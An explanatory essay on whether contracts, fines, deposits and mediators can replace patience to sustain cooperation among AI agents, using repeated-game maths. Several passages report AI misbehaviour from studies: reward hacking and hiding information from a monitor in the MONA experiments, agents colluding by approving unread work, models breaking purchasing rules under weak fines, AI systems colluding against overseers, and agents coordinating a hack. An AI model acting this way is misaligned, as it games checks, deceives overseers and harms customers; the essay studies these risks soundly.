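# Contracts, mechanisms and external enforcement as substitutes for patience in AI agents

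## Why does cooperation seem to need patience, and what could take its place?

Self-interested parties often cooperate because they expect to deal with each other again. Two firms, or two people who trade every week, can each threaten to stop cooperating if the other cheats, and the threat works as long as both care enough about future dealings. Game theorists have known this since the 1950s, and it now matters for AI agents. An AI agent is software, often built on a large language model, that acts for a person or firm (its principal) and may buy, sell, negotiate or check another agent's work. Developers can partly control how much weight an agent gives to later payoffs. Giving them heavy weight makes the agent a more reliable partner, but it can also help two agents keep prices high for customers or cover for each other against the people who oversee them. Developers could instead build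 agents that ignore the future and rely on something outside them, such as a contract, a platform or a court, to reward and penalise what they do now.

### The prisoner's dilemma, once and repeated

The usual model of the problem is the prisoner's dilemma. Two players each choose to cooperate or defect without seeing the other's choice. The first number in each cell below is the row player's payoff.

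| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **Defect** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

The four payoffs have standard letters: T = 3 for the temptation to defect on a cooperator, R = 2 for mutual cooperation, P = 1 for mutual defection and S = 0 for the exploited cooperator. A player gets 1 more by defecting, whatever the other player does. In a one-shot game, where players cannot reward or punish each other in later rounds, two self-interested players therefore end up with 1 each, although both would prefer 2. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested six recent language models on this game with these payoffs, along with three other dilemmas, and found that the models defected throughout in single encounters.

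When a game repeats, players also weigh future payoffs. The discount factor, δ, is the weight a player gives to a payoff one round later relative to the same payoff now, so a payoff two rounds away counts for δ². For a firm, δ mostly reflects the interest rate and equals 1/(1 + r) at a rate of r per round, as *The Economics of Tacit Collusion* (Ivaldi, Jullien and colleagues, 2003) explained to the European Commission. It can also stand for the chance of another round. Tewolde and colleagues use it this way, tossing a biased coin after each round to decide whether play continues. Cooperation depends on this uncertainty, because if both players know which round is the last, they defect in it. They then have no future cooperation to protect in the round before, so they defect there too, and so on back to the first round.

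Now suppose that both players follow a rule called grim trigger: cooperate until someone defects, then defect for ever. A player who keeps cooperating receives

R + δR + δ²R + … = R/(1 − δ).

A player who defects now takes T once and P in every later round, which comes to

T + δP/(1 − δ).

Cooperating is at least as good when R/(1 − δ) ≥ T + δP/(1 − δ). Multiplying through by (1 − δ) and rearranging gives

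δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P) = (3 − 2)/(3 − 1) = 1/2.

The numerator is the immediate gain from cheating. The denominator is that gain plus R − P, the amount the cheater loses in each later round. At δ = 0.9, cooperation is worth 20 and cheating 12, but at δ = 0.4 cheating is worth more, about 3.7 compared with 3.3 for cooperation. "Patience" here means only a δ high enough for future payoffs to change what a player does now.

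At least in a game like this, no other threat can get impatient players to cooperate when grim trigger fails. In *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information*, Fudenberg and Maskin (1986) give a prisoner's dilemma with the same threshold of 1/2. Below that threshold, the only equilibrium (a set of strategies from which no player gains by departing alone) has both players defecting in every round.

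### The folk theorem, and two sellers

The folk theorem shows that, in general, many outcomes are possible above the threshold. If players are patient enough and the game goes on indefinitely, any outcome that gives each player more than the lowest payoff the others can force on them can be an equilibrium. Fudenberg and Maskin proved a demanding version, in which carrying out a punishment must also be in the punishers' own interest. Their result holds for every two-player game and, under a technical condition, for games with more players.

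In the game above the floor is 1, since a player who always defects never gets less. Patient players therefore have an equilibrium in which each gets 2. They have another in which one player always cooperates while the other defects in two rounds out of five, for averages of 1.2 and 2.4. Permanent defection is still an equilibrium. The theorem identifies the outcomes that patience makes possible, but it can't be used to predict which one the players will reach. Ivaldi and colleagues concede the same about real industries.

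Nobody outside the game figures in the theorem, and this is where the trouble starts. Ivaldi and colleagues take two firms that sell the same product at the same unit cost. If they met once, each would undercut the other until the price fell to cost and profit to nothing. Suppose instead that they keep the price high and share a total profit of π per period. A firm that shades its price takes the whole of π once, then faces a price war and earns nothing more. Keeping the price up is worthwhile if

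(π/2)/(1 − δ) ≥ π, that is, if δ ≥ 1/2.

This is the grim-trigger formula again, with T = π, R = π/2 and P = 0. With n sellers the threshold rises to 1 − 1/n, so at δ = 0.6 two sellers could sustain even the monopoly price, while three would have to sell at cost. The sellers are cooperating with each other, but buyers pay a supracompetitive price, meaning one above the one-shot equilibrium.

Firms can collude without ever communicating. Economists call collusion tacit when expected retaliation sustains it without an agreement, and explicit when it rests on an agreement. High prices alone do not establish either. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) insist on evidence of a scheme of reward and punishment behind the prices. They found one in simulated markets, where simple trial-and-error learning programs learned to punish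 price cuts without communicating or being instructed to collude.

A seller's δ falls below the two-seller threshold of 1/2 only if its interest rate exceeds 100 per cent per period. A shop that changes its prices daily and borrows at 5 per cent a year has a δ of about 0.9999. Ordinary commercial impatience is therefore far too weak to break up collusion between two such sellers, and anyone who wants pricing agents with a low δ will have to build them that way.

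### Two kinds of short horizon

Developers can try to build AI agents that give no weight to the future beyond some point, because reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding what it does, has a discount factor that sets how much later rewards count. Such agents are usually called "myopic", but the word has two meanings, and the difference matters here. A step-myopic agent gives no weight to anything after the current step, which is one action and the response that follows it. An episode-myopic agent may plan as far ahead as it likes within an episode, which is a whole run of steps such as one task from start to finish, but it gives no weight to anything after the episode ends. The essay *Non-myopia stories* uses the word in this second sense.

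If a pricing agent's episode is a single day's trading, with one price set in the morning, step myopia and episode myopia both make each day a one-shot game. But if the episode covers a year of daily prices, with no fixed end, an episode-myopic agent has reason to fear retaliation the next day. It will behave like a patient firm, so calling it myopic would be misleading. In *AI safety via market making*, Evan Hubinger suspects that step myopia is easier to enforce than episode myopia, because the overseer only has to detect whether the agent plans across steps at all, not whether its plans stop at the end of the episode.

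Training an agent on only immediate reward may also fail to make it care only about the present. *Open Problems with Myopia* makes this point by distinguishing myopic training from myopic cognition. Even an agent that does care only about the present might act as if it cared about the future. In the essay's example, pressing a button gives an agent a reward of 1 in this episode and a loss of 10 in the next. An agent that gives the next episode no weight should press. But if it believes its predecessor reasoned as it does, it may conclude that if it presses, its predecessor probably pressed too, and it has already inherited the loss of 10. On that reasoning, not pressing leaves it 9 better off. Whether real systems will reason this way is very uncertain. The possibility matters because such agents could cooperate over time however low their discount factors.

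### Why some designers want short horizons

The best-developed case for myopia comes from work on reward hacking, in which a system earns high reward in a way its designers would reject if they understood it. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) addresses hacks that take several steps, where an early action sets up a later reward. Its method trains each step only on its immediate reward, which amounts to a discount factor of zero. To keep the agent useful, the method adds to that reward an overseer's judgement of how much the step seems likely to help later. The agent still takes steps that help later, but only those whose value the overseer can see in advance.

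In one experiment with MONA, a language model wrote tests for a programming problem and then code, which the experimenters scored against the model's own tests. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to write correct but trivial tests, and code that passed them but did badly on better tests it had not seen. The model trained with MONA earned less measured reward but wrote better code. In another experiment, a model had to summarise a loan application without revealing the applicant's nationality, then decide on the loan from its summary. Ordinary training taught the model to convey the nationality through the tone of the summary without the monitor detecting it. The model trained with MONA did not learn to do this.

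The protection does not cover hacks that fit inside one step. It also failed when the experimenters replaced the overseer's forecast with the actual results of having a frozen copy of the model finish the task. Training this way limits the agent's ability, since the agent will not learn even a brilliant plan if its overseer cannot recognise it as good. Farquhar and colleagues think the method is probably unnecessary for the systems of early 2025 and propose it for much more capable ones.

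In these experiments the agent coordinates with its own later steps, but other designers worry about coordination between agents, because many plans for supervising advanced AI use one system to check another. *Non-myopia stories* points out that two AI systems that debate repeatedly in front of a human judge are in something like a repeated prisoner's dilemma, and systems that care about later debates could cooperate at the judge's expense. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* argues that a monitor interested only in its own reward for the current episode has no straightforward incentive to collude with the system it watches. The essay also warns that such narrow motives may not last in deployment, because one copy that picks up a long-term goal might pass it on to others through shared memory.

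METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated an incident in July 2026 in which OpenAI agents used an unsanctioned message board to coordinate a hack of the AI company Hugging Face over several days. The incident is good evidence that agents can coordinate against their operators' wishes. It is weaker evidence about how short horizons affect cooperation, because agents that happen to want the same thing can work together without the threat of retaliation.

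A second recent case shows how easily the two get mixed up. *PROVE* (Luo, Fu and colleagues, 2026) studied pairs of agents that checked each other's work over ten rounds. An agent could accept its partner's work only after reading the complete log, but a limit on message length made it impossible to send the log, so the only permitted verdict was to reject. Yet the partner's work was correct about 87 per cent of the time, and the feedback marked each rejection of correct work as a mistake. No pair colluded in the first round, but across the whole interaction both agents approved each other's unread work in 65 per cent of rounds.

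The agents needed several rounds of feedback to learn this habit, so in that sense it is a product of the long horizon, as Luo and colleagues describe it. But the incentive exists even in a single round. A correct verdict earned 10, so accepting blindly was worth 8.7 on average and rejecting 1.3. An agent that understood this would accept in round one even with δ = 0. The incentive depends on neither patience nor retaliation, so making the agents care less about the future would not help, though wiping their memory might. New training that rewarded verdicts for the evidence behind them did work, cutting the figure to 1 per cent.

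### Enforcement in place of patience

Suppose a developer manages to build agents with no effective concern for later rounds. The threat of retaliation no longer deters them, so any cooperation that depended on it ends, including desirable cooperation. In the game above, the payoff to each of two honest traders falls from 2 to 1.

The proposal is to accept that loss and make up for it with external enforcement, meaning rewards, penalties or restrictions that come from someone or something other than the players' own future behaviour. This could be a contract, which is a binding rule, accepted by the parties, that moves payoffs between them according to what they do. It could also be a mediator, a third party to which the players may hand their decision and which acts for them by a published rule. A platform's terms or the law might serve as well. The consequence must count within the step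 or episode the agent cares about. MONA already does something similar for a single agent by moving the foresight out of the agent and into a reward that somebody else sets.

External enforcement is attractive because an enforcer could, in principle, back an honest trading relationship and refuse to back a price-fixing ring. Retaliation can sustain both, along with any other outcome that leaves every agent above its payoff floor, and more patient agents are better at sustaining either. The proposal works only if two separate claims are true.

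The first claim is that enforcement recovers the cooperation people want. Under a suitable contract, mediator, platform rule or law, myopic agents should do about as well as patient agents would without enforcement, across a wide enough range of dealings to matter. Cases where people want cooperation that the enforcer cannot observe, or that nobody thought to write a rule for, count against this claim.

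The second claim is that tacit collusion will still not be possible, because myopic agents, which ignore future retaliation, should have no way to keep prices above the competitive level. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2026) provides some early support, since pairs of myopic sellers in its simulated markets charged roughly the competitive price. The claim fails if myopic agents reach high prices by some means other than retaliation. Even if it holds, it would be of little use if sellers used the new enforcement devices to set the high price by contract.

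Evidence for the first claim does not support the second, and may even count against it. A contract that raises two myopic traders' payoffs from 1 to 2 shows that enforcement can substitute for patience, but two myopic sellers could also use the same contract.

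## How much enforcement replaces how much patience?

A fine and a concern for later rounds both make defection less attractive, so one can make up for a shortage of the other. Economists have long treated them as alternatives. *For Better or Forever* (Sobel, 2006) contrasts partnerships that rest on the value of the relationship with those that rest on legal institutions. In the prisoner's dilemma, we can calculate exactly how large a fine replaces a given amount of patience.

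### The exchange rate

Suppose an enforcer detects each defection with probability q and collects a fine F in the same round. It does so in every round, including those in which the players are defecting to punish an earlier defection. Defecting then costs an extra qF on average each time. If both players follow grim trigger, one who keeps cooperating still receives R/(1 − δ), while one who defects now receives

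(T − qF) + δ(P − qF)/(1 − δ).

Setting the first at least as high as the second, multiplying through by (1 − δ) and rearranging gives

qF ≥ (1 − δ)(T − R) − δ(R − P).

The first term on the right is the immediate gain from defecting. The second is the loss from the partner's retaliation, which grows with δ. The expected fine has to cover the difference. With the payoffs used so far (T = 3, R = 2, P = 1) the condition becomes

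qF ≥ 1 − 2δ.

An agent with δ = 0 therefore needs an expected fine of 1, which is exactly what it gains by defecting. At δ = 0.25 an expected fine of 0.5 is enough, and at δ = 0.5 retaliation does the whole job. The fine itself must be larger the less often the enforcer catches anyone:

| δ | Expected fine needed (qF) | Fine if q = 1 | Fine if q = 0.5 | Fine if q = 0.25 | Fine if q = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
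| 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 10 |
| 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

These are minimum figures, at which the agent is indifferent, so a designer would want a margin. Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Get It in Writing*, use the same game with 3 subtracted from every payoff. They make each defector pay the other player 1.5, which makes cooperation the better choice in a single round whatever the other player does. They assume certain detection, but by the formula their fine would still work if the enforcer caught more than two-thirds of defections.

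The middle rows of the table depend on both fines and retaliation. The threat to retaliate is believable because a player facing a defector gets 1 − qF by defecting and 0 by cooperating. These rows also assume that the enforcer keeps fining defections after cooperation breaks down. If it fined only the first defection, the expected fine needed at δ = 0.25 would rise from 0.5 to about 0.67.

### Catching more defectors or fining them more

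Only the product qF appears in the condition, so a one-in-ten chance of losing 10 deters as well as a certain loss of 1. In *Crime and Punishment*, first published in 1968, Becker (1974) pointed out that catching offenders costs money, while a bigger fine costs society almost nothing. If offenders care only about average outcomes (economists call them risk-neutral), the cheapest policy is therefore to catch very few of them and impose enormous fines on those few. Polinsky and Shavell (1998), in *Public Enforcement of Law*, give an example with a harm of $1,000. A 25 per cent chance of a $4,000 fine makes the expected fine equal to the harm, and so does a 10 per cent chance of a $10,000 fine, which requires much less spending on detection.

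Becker also reports that judges commonly believe the certainty of punishment deters more than its size. In his model that can be true only if offenders like risk. Reinforcement learning usually trains agents to maximise average reward, which makes them risk-neutral about reward, so in his model rare, large fines would deter them as well as frequent, small ones with the same average, and would be cheaper to enforce. But an agent that learns by trial and error must be fined before it can learn from the fine, so certainty matters more for it than the model suggests. At q = 0.01, an agent that defects 100 times still has a 37 per cent chance of never having been fined, and until its first fine all its experience favours defecting.

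Language models don't have to learn this way, because someone can tell them about the fine. They don't simply calculate expected value either. Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026), in *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, had twelve models act as a company's purchasing assistant. A regulation required certified suppliers, the cheapest of which charged $5,200. An uncertified supplier charged $2,800, so breaking the rule saved $2,400. Gemini 3 Flash complied every time when the prompt gave the rule as a command and mentioned no penalty. When the prompt added that an audit was unlikely and the fine was $2,400, compliance fell to 34 per cent. With a likely audit and a $7,200 fine, it returned to 100 per cent. Gemma 4 fell from 100 to 48 per cent under the small fine, though five of the twelve models stayed at 100.

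So a fine too small to satisfy the inequality can be worse than no fine, at least for some models. Okamoto and colleagues compare this with a well-known study of day-care centres, where parents picked up their children late more often after a fine was introduced, apparently because they treated it as a price. News of enforcement worked much better. Grok 4.1 Fast complied 8 per cent of the time when the regulation was worded as a neutral statement of fact and carried the weak penalty, and 92 per cent of the time when it was also told that another company had been fined.

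*Law in Silico* (2025) reports a more conventional result. Its simulated citizens, also language models, committed fewer crimes when the punishments described to them were more severe. In three scenarios, they committed none once serious consequences were likely. The two results are compatible, since strong penalties worked in both. But we can't learn much from either about agents whose own reward is at stake. The purchasing assistants, for example, were weighing a fine that their company would pay.

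### Fining the wrong player

Enforcers also make mistakes. Let w be the probability that the enforcer fines a player who in fact cooperated. Cooperating now brings R − wF per round, and the condition becomes

(q − w)F ≥ (1 − δ)(T − R) − δ(R − P).

Punishment deters only to the extent that it is more likely after a violation than after compliance. Polinsky and Shavell make the same point about courts. Convicting the innocent weakens deterrence just as acquitting the guilty does, because someone who may be punished anyway has less to lose by offending.

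A larger fine can restore the incentive to cooperate, but it also increases what honest players lose to wrongful fines. If two agents have δ = 0 and an enforcer catches half of all defections, a fine of 2 is enough when cooperators are never fined. If the enforcer also fines cooperators 10 per cent of the time, the fine must rise to 2.5, and each honest player loses an average of 0.25 a round. At a 25 per cent error rate, the fine must be 4 and the average loss is 1, which cancels the whole gain from cooperating. For such agents, an enforcer is worth having only if it fines cooperators less than half as often as defectors. This assumes that neither player receives the fines. If each fine goes to the other player, the wrongful fines cancel out on average but still weaken the incentive to cooperate.

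Players who expect to lose in this way will stay out of the scheme if they can. Polinsky and Shavell note the same side effect in law, where wrongful fines discourage people from taking part in useful activities.

Punishment by other agents can fail even more completely. In one experiment in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026), groups of four language-model agents decided over ten rounds how much to contribute to a common pot. In one version, they could impose costly sanctions on each other after seeing who had given what. Such sanctions raise contributions among people, but they did not increase cooperation at any model size tested. Some of the models punished the most generous contributor from the first round, so for them w was higher than q. Misdirected punishment can't be the whole explanation, since the 32-billion-parameter model tended to punish low contributors,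 as people usually do, and its groups didn't cooperate more either.

A dishonest enforcer imposes wrongful fines on purpose. Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin (2026), in *Guardrails Between Agents*, simulated a town in which agents, all driven by a Grok model, could rob and attack each other. In one study the agents belonged to three organisations, one of which ran the central host that judged reports of crime. When that organisation cheated, the host upheld all 55 of the organisation's false reports against innocent agents and none of 42 complaints against the organisation's own agents. Those agents faced a q of zero, so no fine of any size could have deterred them.

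### Agents with nothing to lose

A fine only deters up to the amount the offender can pay. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, gives the example of someone with $30,000 who might cause an accident and owe $100,000. That liability is no worse for them than one of $30,000. Shavell proves that when people must pay for any accident they cause, those with few enough assets take no care at all.

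If A is the most that the enforcer can take from an agent, the condition for the standard game becomes qA ≥ 1 − 2δ, however large the official fine. An agent with δ = 0 that faces a 10 per cent chance of detection must have at least 10 to lose, which is five rounds of earnings from mutual cooperation. If it has only 2 to lose, the enforcer must catch at least half of all defections. Becker's cheap policy of rare detection and large fines is therefore hardest to use against poor agents. A software agent with no money of its own cannot pay any fine, so the usual remedy is to fine its principal.

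Polinsky and Shavell suggest another way to keep fines affordable, by penalising the dangerous act without waiting for the harm. In their example, a company stores chemicals in a substandard tank that has a 10 per cent chance of rupturing and causing $10 million of damage. If the company pays only after a rupture, it must be able to find $10 million. An expected penalty of $1 million for using the tank gives it the same incentive. The penalty also comes sooner, which is an advantage when the agent is short-sighted.

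A third possibility is to require agents to show, before they start, that they can pay. Shavell (2005) analyses rules that require people to hold a minimum amount of assets or insurance before they engage in a risky activity. The obvious version for software agents is a deposit, which the enforcer keeps if the agent defects and otherwise returns. Whether that works depends on when the agent gets the deposit back.

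### Late fines and deposits

So far every fine has arrived in the same round as the defection. A fine that arrives k rounds later is worth only δᵏ times as much to the agent when it decides, so the condition becomes

δᵏqF ≥ 1 − 2δ.

At δ = 0.25, the expected fine must rise from 0.5 to 2 if it comes one round late, 8 if two rounds late and 32 if three rounds late. At δ = 0.4, a one-round delay raises it only from 0.2 to 0.5. Delay therefore raises the required fine most for the least patient agents, which already need the largest fines. At δ = 0, the left-hand side is zero for any delay, so no late fine has an effect.

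Human offenders provide some evidence that this matters in practice. In Florida, people arrested for a serious crime after their eighteenth birthday go to the adult courts, where the average time in custody per arrest is roughly three to seven times as long as in the juvenile courts. Lee and McCrary (2005), in *Crime, Punishment, and Myopia*, calculated that if this time tripled, offenders with an annual discount factor of 0.95 should cut their odds of arrest by at least 55 per cent on turning 18. *The Deterrence Effect of Prison* (2017), a later version of the study, estimates a fall of about 2 per cent in the log-odds of offending and rules out falls of 11 per cent or more. Taken at face value, the 2005 estimates imply an annual discount factor below 0.1. Lee and McCrary think it more likely that offenders discount the next few weeks steeply and later years more normally, but they don't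 rule out that offenders misjudge the penalties.

Discounting is another reason the certainty of a penalty might matter more than its size. Mungan and Klick (2015), in *Discounting and Criminals' Implied Risk Preferences*, consider a thief who buries the loot and can enjoy it only after leaving prison. A higher chance of conviction makes the wait more likely, while a longer sentence only extends a wait that has already removed much of the loot's present value. Offenders like this respond more to certainty even if they dislike risk, which Becker's simpler model does not allow. But raising q to 1 does not deter fully myopic agents if the whole penalty comes too late for them to count it.

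At δ = 0.25, investigating for one more round is therefore worthwhile only if it makes detection more than four times as likely. With a fully myopic agent, waiting is never worthwhile, so the enforcer has to act on what it can prove by the end of the round.

A deposit has the same problem as a late fine, even though the enforcer holds the money from the start. Suppose the agent hands over D and gets it back k rounds later unless the enforcer has detected a defection. When the agent decides how to act, the refund is worth δᵏD to it if it cooperates and (1 − q)δᵏD if it defects. The difference is qδᵏD, the same as for a late fine of size D. A fully myopic agent defects once it has paid, because nothing it does now will bring the money back within the time it cares about. It would not volunteer for the scheme either, since it counts the payment but not the refund.

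The deposit does work if the enforcer returns it within the same round. The agent then doesn't discount the loss, so a deposit of 1/q is enough at δ = 0. The enforcer also doesn't have to collect from an agent that may have spent its money. An agent with no assets still depends on its principal to provide the deposit.

How soon the loss must come depends on the kind of myopia. For a step-myopic agent, it must come within the current step. For an episode-myopic agent that does not discount within its episode, it can come at any time before the episode ends. If a trading agent's episode is one day, settlement at the close of business deters it, but settlement the next morning is too late.

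### Penalties the agent will count

Some dealings are easy to settle within so short a time. A platform can check whether a payment has arrived and release the goods or the deposit at once. It may even be able to block a forbidden action before it takes effect, which removes the need for a fine. Hyland-Wood and colleagues compared blocking crimes with punishing them in their simulated town. When the system blocked crimes in advance, no run had any crime, and the system stopped 341 attempts across 18 runs. When it punished crimes afterwards, one agent committed at least 86 per cent of them, received 54 of the 57 sanctions in one study, and typically offended again within an hour of game time. Two of the three authors designed the blocking protocol, and the prompt had set this agent up to offend, so the contrast is probably starker than it would be elsewhere. Still, blocking doesn't require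 the agent to have patience or assets, though it does require a rule that can recognise the forbidden act in advance.

Many defections become apparent only later, as when a supplier delivers work with a hidden fault. For these, the remaining option is to build the penalty into the agent's training reward. Christoffersen and colleagues do this in their simulations, where a contract changes the agents' rewards directly. They point out that agents can't "break" such a contract, because the reward they maximise already includes the fine. Agents also don't need assets to cover the fine, since a reward can go as far below zero as the designer likes. Their general theorem uses this freedom to allow transfers as large as the most an agent could earn over the entire game.

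During training, an agent can also learn from a late penalty as if it had been immediate, because a developer who discovers a hidden fault after a month can subtract the penalty from the reward for the step in which the agent caused it. What the agent learns then has to carry over to deployment, where no one may be computing the penalty. Describing a fine in the prompt is no substitute, as the purchasing assistants showed.

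If an agent is meant to be myopic, penalizing it based on later events could teach it to care about them, much as MONA's protection failed once actual results replaced the overseer's forecast. It is safer to use later evidence only to establish what the agent did in the step, and to fine it for that.

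## How do contracts and mediators make cooperation pay in a single encounter?

So far, an outside enforcer has set the fine. That enforcer needs to know which behaviour to discourage and how large the fine should be, but nobody will have worked this out in advance for most dealings between software agents. The agents often know these things themselves, and if they can agree on penalties before they act, the enforcer only has to carry out the agreement. They can also hand their decisions to a mediator, which may not need penalties.

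### A contract against defection

In the contracts that Christoffersen and colleagues study, payments can depend on the state of the agents' environment as well as on their actions. Whatever one agent pays, others receive. One agent proposes a contract, and it takes effect unless another agent vetoes it. Some contracts also include a one-off payment on signing. The agents can still act however they like, but their rewards now depend on the contract too.

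When each defector pays the other player 1.5, as in their example, the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0 becomes:

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 2, 2 | 1.5, 1.5 |
| **Defect** | 1.5, 1.5 | 1, 1 |

If both defect, the two payments cancel. Under the contract, cooperating earns 0.5 more than defecting whatever the other player does, and any payment above 1 would also make cooperating the better choice. The players have good reason to sign, since each gets 2 with the contract and 1 without it.

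Weaker devices don't achieve this. Suppose agents can reward each other but can't bind themselves to do so. Once the other player has cooperated, a self-interested agent gains nothing by paying for it, so nobody expects payment and nobody cooperates. A binding promise to act in a certain way can also fail if no payment is attached, because the agent making it may gain nothing from it. In the simulated game Cleanup, agents earn reward by eating apples, which grow only while a nearby river is clean. Cleaning the river earns nothing. A self-interested agent wouldn't bind itself to clean while another eats, but it would sign a contract that paid it for each square of river it cleaned. The agent that eats would offer such a contract because the extra apples are worth more to it than the payments.

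### Why every equilibrium is efficient

Christoffersen and colleagues chose the payment of 1.5 by hand. They also prove, more generally, that if one agent may propose any contract and everyone can observe the state and all actions, the agents maximise their total payoff in every subgame-perfect equilibrium. In such an equilibrium, no player relies on a threat it would not carry out.

The proof first sets an upper limit on the proposer's payoff. Other agents will veto any contract that leaves them worse off than having none. In the prisoner's dilemma, each player earns 1 without a contract and the two can earn at most 4 in total, so the proposer can get at most 4 − 1 = 3. With more agents, the limit is the largest possible total minus what all the others would earn without a contract.

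Some contract reaches this limit. Its penalties are large enough that every agent sticks to the behaviour that maximises the total payoff, and its signing payments transfer everything the other agents would gain to the proposer. In the prisoner's dilemma, the other player pays 1 to sign and both players then cooperate, leaving the proposer with 3 and the other player with 1.

This leaves the other player indifferent, so it might refuse. But if it did, the proposer could ask for 0.99 instead, and the other player would strictly prefer to sign. Asking for 0.999 would be better still for the proposer, and so on, so it would have no best offer. An equilibrium requires every player to make a best choice, so there is no equilibrium in which the other player refuses. The proposer gets 3 only if the total is 4, so the contract that is best for the proposer also maximises the total.

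The same argument implies that the proposer gets the whole gain from cooperation. A self-interested proposer wouldn't offer the even-handed contract in the table, because adding a signing fee of just under 1 would earn it almost 3. Christoffersen and colleagues regard this as clearly unfair in some settings, though it may not matter for a fleet of robots deciding where each should go. It would matter to two firms whose agents trade with each other, because which agent proposes determines how the firms share the profit, and the theorem doesn't limit how lopsided the split can be.

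Having only one proposer also matters, because Christoffersen and colleagues find that some equilibria are no longer optimal when several agents can propose contracts. The enforcer must also be able to tell who broke the rules, so the contract normally has to refer to the agents' actions. It can refer to the resulting state alone if each agent's violation would lead to a different state that could not have arisen had everyone complied. Two agents jointly responsible for a clean river don't meet this condition if the enforcer sees only that the river is dirty.

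The theorem covers every discount factor δ from 0 up to, but not including, 1. The transfers it needs are smallest for myopic agents (δ = 0), for whom transfers no larger than the biggest payoff available in one step are enough. A patient agent may also have future earnings at stake, which the contract must be able to outweigh.

The proof assumes that agents count the payoffs from play without discounting when they decide whether to sign, so it covers myopic agents only if signing and playing both fall within the time they care about. If signing is one step and playing is the next, a step-myopic agent sees no benefit in a contract. A designer would have to combine the two into one step or use agents that are myopic only between episodes.

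The other limit is that the agents maximise their total payoff as they themselves value it, which with δ = 0 means the total for the current step. A contract can therefore replace the patience that retaliation requires, but not the patience needed to look after a resource. Agents running fishing boats could sign a perfect contract, divide today's work efficiently and still empty the lake. The same problem arises wherever today's actions use up something that people will want tomorrow. It doesn't arise in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, because nothing done in one round changes the payoffs available in the next.

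### Do learning agents find these contracts?

The theorem applies to agents that reason perfectly about each other. To see what learning agents do, Christoffersen and colleagues trained groups of two, four and eight agents on five games, two of which were single-move games. The first of these two was a prisoner's dilemma for any number of players, and its two-player version has exactly the payoffs used here. In the second, each agent could invest up to one unit in a fund that returned 1.2 times the total, split equally. With eight agents, an investor gets back only 0.15 of each unit it invests, so on its own it would invest nothing, although everyone gains if everyone invests.

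The other three games took place over many steps. In Harvest, apples grew faster when more were left nearby, but agents had an incentive to eat too many too soon. Cleanup was the game with the river, and Emergency Merge simulated traffic in which cars could make way for an emergency vehicle. Training lasted a million steps for the single-move games and ten million for the others.

Christoffersen and colleagues compared contracts with three alternatives. In the first, a single controller chose every agent's actions to maximise the total reward. In the second, each agent maximised its own reward. In the third, agents could make gifts at every step. The limit on gifts was generally the same as the limit on contract transfers, but the researchers set it lower in Emergency Merge because gifts worked better that way.

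They also trained agents to use contracts in two ways. The first was an ordinary learning algorithm, which has to learn how to negotiate and how to act under a contract at the same time. An agent can't tell what a contract is worth until the agents have learned to respond to it, and by then the agent may have learned to reject that contract. The second was their own method, MOCA (Multi-Objective Contract Augmentation Learning), which first trains agents to act under many different contracts and then has them choose between contracts.

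With MOCA, total reward was close to the central controller's after the same training time, and higher in some of the complex games. The controller presumably did worse in those games because it had to search through every combination of the agents' actions. Even the ordinary algorithm came close to the best possible total in several games.

The results are encouraging, but the experiments tested less than the theorem covers. *Mediated Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Ivanov, Zisman and Chernyshev, 2023) points out that the experimenters decided what each contract would reward or penalise, and the agents learned only how much to pay. Choosing what to pay for is often the hard part. The agents also trained with a discount factor of 0.99, so the results for the longer games don't show how myopic agents would perform. The single-move games are better evidence on this point because agents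 have no later move in which to retaliate.

*Formal contracts mitigate social dilemmas in multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Haupt, Christoffersen and colleagues, 2024) extends the theory to agents that see only part of what is going on. The theory no longer guarantees the best possible total welfare for such agents, but the paper proves that allowing a richer set of contracts leads to higher welfare. A richer set also gives the agents more contracts to explore, so the designer's choice of which contracts to allow depends on how much the agents can learn rather than on incentives.

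*Mitigating Generative Agent Social Dilemmas* extended contracts to language-model agents playing Minecraft and added a mechanism for judging whether the agents had kept their contracts. In *Principal-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a principal guides a learning agent through a series of contracts. For a task with T steps and fully known rules, the method finds a subgame-perfect equilibrium in at most T + 1 rounds of computation.

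### When anyone can promise to pay

Economists who studied agents that could promise payments without anyone's consent found that a veto matters a great deal.

In *Endogenous Games and Mechanisms* (Jackson and Wilkie 2000, published in 2005), all players announce binding promises at the same time, before they play. A promise has the form "if we take these actions, I will pay you this much". Everyone sees the promises, a court can enforce them, and making them costs nothing. Jackson and Wilkie show that the outcome is still often inefficient. Many economists would expect an efficient one, following Ronald Coase's argument that people who can bargain freely will find any deal that benefits them all.

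In the paper's example, which is another prisoner's dilemma, two people can each pay 5 to provide one unit of a public good. The first unit is worth 4 to each of them and the second is worth 3. If both contribute, each ends up with 4 + 3 − 5 = 2. If only one does, the contributor gets −1 and the other gets 4. If neither does, both get 0.

Suppose each promises to pay the other 2 for contributing. That just cancels the gain from free-riding, so both contributing is now an equilibrium. But one of them, say Ann, can do better by making a different promise while Bob's stays the same. She promises to pay Bob 10 if she herself contributes, and 1.1 if he contributes and she doesn't. The payoffs, with Ann's first, become:

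| | Bob contributes | Bob doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| **Ann contributes** | −6, 10 | −9, 12 |
| **Ann doesn't** | 2.9, 0.1 | 0, 0 |

Ann has made contributing so expensive for herself that she won't do it. Bob knows this, and contributes because a payoff of 0.1 is better than 0. Ann gets 2.9 instead of 2, while the total falls from 4 to 3. She never has to pay the 10, because its only purpose is to commit her to not contributing. Since Bob could do the same to her, the pair of helpful promises is not stable.

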